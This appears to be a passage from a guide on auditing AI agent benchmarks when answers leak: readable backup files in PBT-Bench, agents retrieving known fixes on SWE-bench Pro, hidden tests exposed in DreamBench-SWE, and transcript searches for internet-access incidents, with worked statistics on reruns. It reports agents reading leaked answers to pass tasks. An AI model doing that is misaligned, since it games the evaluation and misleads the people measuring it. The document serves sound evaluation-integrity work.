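Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It first selected the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that contained signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

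Finding known cases again is a useful check, much like catching a seeded leak, but finding four serious incidents is little evidence of how often the search misses subtler ones. The number of runs with an open connection is also larger than seven. A tester concerned with scores would need that count, because an agent can look up an answer online without causing an incident.

For the date parser, the tester should use the launch records to list the runs to search, including any that crashed, and confirm that all 120 have a request log.

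### The readable backup files in PBT-Bench

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find bugs by writing property-based tests, which state a rule the code must always obey and check it on many random inputs. The benchmark inserts bugs into Python libraries with the program `patch`. In the first version of the harness, `patch` sometimes left behind `.orig` backups of the files it changed. An agent could compare a backup with the current file and see the inserted bug.

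The main series had 4,800 runs, covering eight models, two prompts and 100 problems, with three runs of each combination. Jing and colleagues searched the transcripts for five ways of reading a `.orig` file:

- comparing it with another file using `diff`
- printing it with `cat`, `head` or `tail`
- searching it with `grep`
- opening it in Python
- viewing it in the agent's file editor

The search found a match in 383 workspaces, or 8.0%. Going by this list, it could miss an agent that printed a backup with `sed` or used a wildcard, as in `cat parser.py*`. Even if a hand check of 75 unmatched transcripts found no such cases, up to 5% of the 4,417 unmatched runs, or about 220, could still be misses.

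Jing and colleagues changed the harness to delete the backups after patching. If any of the three runs of a combination had matched, they repeated all three. The repeats covered 224 combinations and 672 workspaces, or 14% of the series, and the published results exclude the old runs from those combinations.

### Why repeating only the matched runs biases the result

Suppose an agent solves a problem in half of its runs, and a leaked file doesn't help it. The agent opens the file only when it is stuck, which happens in half of the failing runs and none of the passing ones. A search for runs that opened the file then finds a quarter of all runs, all of them failures. If the tester repeats only these runs, these failures get another chance to pass, while all the original passes are kept.

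| What the tester does | Expected pass rate |
|---|---|
| Keeps every run | 50% |
| Drops the matched runs | 66.7% |
| Repeats only the matched runs | 62.5% |
| Repeats all three runs of a combination if any of them matched | 57.0% |
| Repeats every run that had the file | 50% |

Keeping every run gives the right answer here only because the file is useless. The bias can also be in the opposite direction, for instance if thorough agents open more files and solve more problems.

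Jing and colleagues' rule reduces this bias but may not remove it. A combination keeps its original runs only if none of its three agents opened a backup, and in the example most of those combinations went well. Repeating every run whose workspace contained a backup would have avoided the bias, because the backup was there before the agent did anything.

### What the non-significant test shows

Jing and colleagues also tested whether reading a backup changed recall, the share of a problem's bugs that the agent found. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on 160 "mixed" combinations, which appear to be those with both matched and unmatched runs. This test takes the difference within each combination, ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance. The result was p = 0.31, which means that if reading a backup made no difference, chance would produce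 an imbalance at least this large 31% of the time.

The test therefore provides no good evidence that the backups changed recall, but it doesn't rule out an effect. Jing and colleagues describe the repeat as hygiene rather than a correction for inflated scores, a stronger claim than the test alone can support.

Assuming the differences had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, a test with 160 pairs would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 8 points, and could easily miss a smaller one. An 8-point effect in 8% of the runs would move the average over the whole series by only about 0.6 points. The same effect could matter more for a model whose agents opened backups often.

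The comparison could also hide a benefit. Suppose agents open a backup when they are struggling, and reading it raises their recall from 40% to 60%. If the agents that didn't need the backup also reach 60%, the two groups look the same.

To claim that a leak made no practical difference, a tester should choose the largest acceptable difference in advance, such as 3 points, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the leak's effect lies between −3 and 3. In its main comparison, *DreamBench-SWE* reports p = 0.518 for two memory systems that passed 95 and 89 of 180 tasks. The paper describes this as a failure to reject the hypothesis of no difference and explicitly states that it is not evidence that the systems are equivalent.

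Closing a leak can change scores a great deal. Jain, writing for the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that Opus 4.8 Max's score on a coding benchmark fell from 87.1% to 73.0% after the company sealed the git history and restricted internet access. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These are a vendor's figures, and the restrictions may also have blocked ordinary documentation.

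Cursor's auditing agent judged that in 63% of Opus's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks, Opus retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. If the scores come from the same benchmark, counting those runs as failures would have given about 32%, far below the 73% Opus scored without access to the fixes. Agents that look up an answer could often have solved the task anyway, so the only way to find the score without the leak is to repeat the runs with the leak closed.

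### When to discard or exclude runs

*DreamBench-SWE* discarded a whole series of runs after an audit found that its agents could read files outside their task folders. A second model, which processed the agents' memory between sessions, could also start in the benchmark's main folder. This made hidden tests and reference solutions accessible. All the runs shared this faulty set-up, so no clean subset remained, whether or not any agent had actually opened the answers.

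For the repeat in containers, three acceptance tests confirmed that the agent and the second model still worked and that neither could read a planted canary. The scores don't show how much the leak mattered. One baseline system scored about 0.73 before the fix, 0.59 in an early table of isolated runs from a single repetition, and 0.727 in a later series of 66 results.

Jing and colleagues excluded runs from a later set because of a different fault, in which a harness process that finished could stop the agents of other processes on the same computer. They had first reported these stops as connection failures. To find the affected runs, they looked for agents that had stopped before finishing, either at about the time another run ended or close to a cluster of similar stops. They identified 106 of 1,500 runs this way.

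They left these runs out of the main figures and calculated a lower bound by counting each one as zero. Opus 4.8 with the main prompt had a recall of 81.2% without its 23 excluded runs and 76.5% with them counted as zero. Counting them as perfect would give 82.3%, so recall over all 400 runs would have been between 76.5% and 82.3%. For Sonnet 4.6 with a shorter prompt, 22 of 100 runs were excluded, and the same calculation gives a range of 61.8% to 83.9%, which is too wide to be very useful.

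Excluding runs is easier to defend here than it would have been for the backup files, because another process ending had little to do with how well an agent was working. Some bias is still possible, since longer runs had more chances to be stopped.

### A decision procedure

The tester should decide how to handle the affected runs before comparing the scores with and without them. Otherwise, they may be tempted to pick whichever rule gives the result they prefer.

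1. **Discard** the series if every run had the fault, or if the records can't show which runs had it.
2. **Repeat** all the affected runs if only part of the series had the fault and the same model and harness version are still available. Include the runs of the other arm from the same batch.
3. **Report separately** if repeating isn't possible. The main result then uses only the unaffected runs, and the tester gives the affected ones in their own row, with bounds.
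4. **Keep** the runs only if the fault could not have changed the comparison by an amount that matters, and state the limit next to the result.

A good reason to keep the runs despite the leak is that the agent's account could not read the leaked folder. The tester can confirm this by trying to open the folder from that account in the saved image. A non-significant test does not justify keeping the runs, because the test may have been too weak to detect the leak's effect.

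If a fault affected scoring but not what the agents received, the tester can re-score the saved output instead of repeating the runs. Jing and colleagues re-scored all 2,000 runs in their later evaluations because the faulty process could have stopped the containers used for scoring as well as the agents.

### The date parser with 12 affected baseline runs

The search by image identifier finds 24 runs, 12 in each arm. The requests show that seven of the 12 baseline agents opened the copy of the skill file. The treated agents already had the skill, so the copy probably made little difference to them.

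The faulty image affected 12 runs, a fifth of the baseline arm. If the copy worked as well as the intended skill in all 12, the earlier bias formula gives an expected difference of 16 points instead of 20.

Before repeating the affected runs, the tester does a trial run in each arm and compares the size of the opening request with that in the original clean runs. If the size has changed for no known reason, repeating all 120 runs is safer. Otherwise, the tester repeats all 24 runs with the correct image, in mixed order, so that any change at the model provider since the first series affects both arms about equally.

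These are invented results:

| Runs used | Baseline passes | Treated passes | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 original runs | 27 of 60 (45.0%) | 36 of 60 (60.0%) | 15.0 points | −3 to 33 |
| The 96 unaffected runs | 19 of 48 (39.6%) | 29 of 48 (60.4%) | 20.8 points | 1 to 40 |
| The 96 unaffected and 24 repeated runs | 24 of 60 (40.0%) | 36 of 60 (60.0%) | 20.0 points | 2 to 38 |

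Eight of the 12 affected baseline runs had passed, compared with five of the 12 replacements. Repeating the runs raises the estimate by 5 points and restores the planned number of runs. Leaving out the affected runs gives nearly the same estimate with a slightly wider interval, so that would have been acceptable if the model had no longer been available.

The tester shouldn't make much of the fact that only the original interval includes zero, because the two intervals overlap almost entirely. If seven of the new baseline runs had passed instead of five, the final interval would also have included zero, and the chance of seven or more passes is about 16% if the true pass rate is 40%. The final estimate is preferable because none of its baseline agents had access to the copy.

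The 24 original runs should stay in the archive, marked as void, so that others can check the decision.

### What to publish about the problem

A reader needs to know what went wrong, which runs it affected, how the tester found them and what the tester did about it. The results before and after the correction should both appear. A statement for the date parser could read:

> On 24 November 2026, 24 of the 120 runs (12 with the skill file and 12 baseline runs without it) used a container image that contained an extra copy of the skill file. The test team learned of the copy on 8 December, identified the affected runs by image ID, and searched the requests of all 120 runs for the folder's name and a phrase from the file. Seven of the 12 baseline agents had opened the copy. The team also read all 24 transcripts and found no further cases, but an agent could have used the file in a script without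 displaying it. Before comparing any scores, the team decided to repeat all 24 runs with the correct image. The difference between the arms was 15 points in the original series (95% interval −3 to 33) and is 20 points in the corrected one (2 to 38). The archive contains the original and repeated runs, both image IDs and the search patterns.

The statement gives both the number of runs that had the copy (24) and the number in which the agent opened it (seven). A reader given only the second number would think the fault affected only seven runs.

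Jing and colleagues published comparable details about the backup files, including the software change that fixed the fault and the rule for repeating runs. They also released a list of the runs that the other fault had stopped.

Analyses that used the old runs also need checking. Jing and colleagues sampled 320 failures before merging the repeated runs into their data. Of these, 28 came from combinations they later repeated, and in 11 of those 28 the agent found the bug in the new run after missing it in the old one. Leaving out all 28 did not change the most common type of failure for any combination of model and prompt.

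They also corrected figures they had given reviewers. The 80.3% recall they had reported for Claude Code came from a single run of the benchmark, and the corrected figure from three runs is 78.6%. Runs they had described as using "maximum" and "default" reasoning effort had used the same setting, because the harness never passed the effort setting to the model.

A tester can publish before an investigation is complete. In its July account, Anthropic said that it was describing its current understanding and would publish updates if details changed. The count was six runs in July and seven in September, so anyone quoting the July figure should check for a later version.
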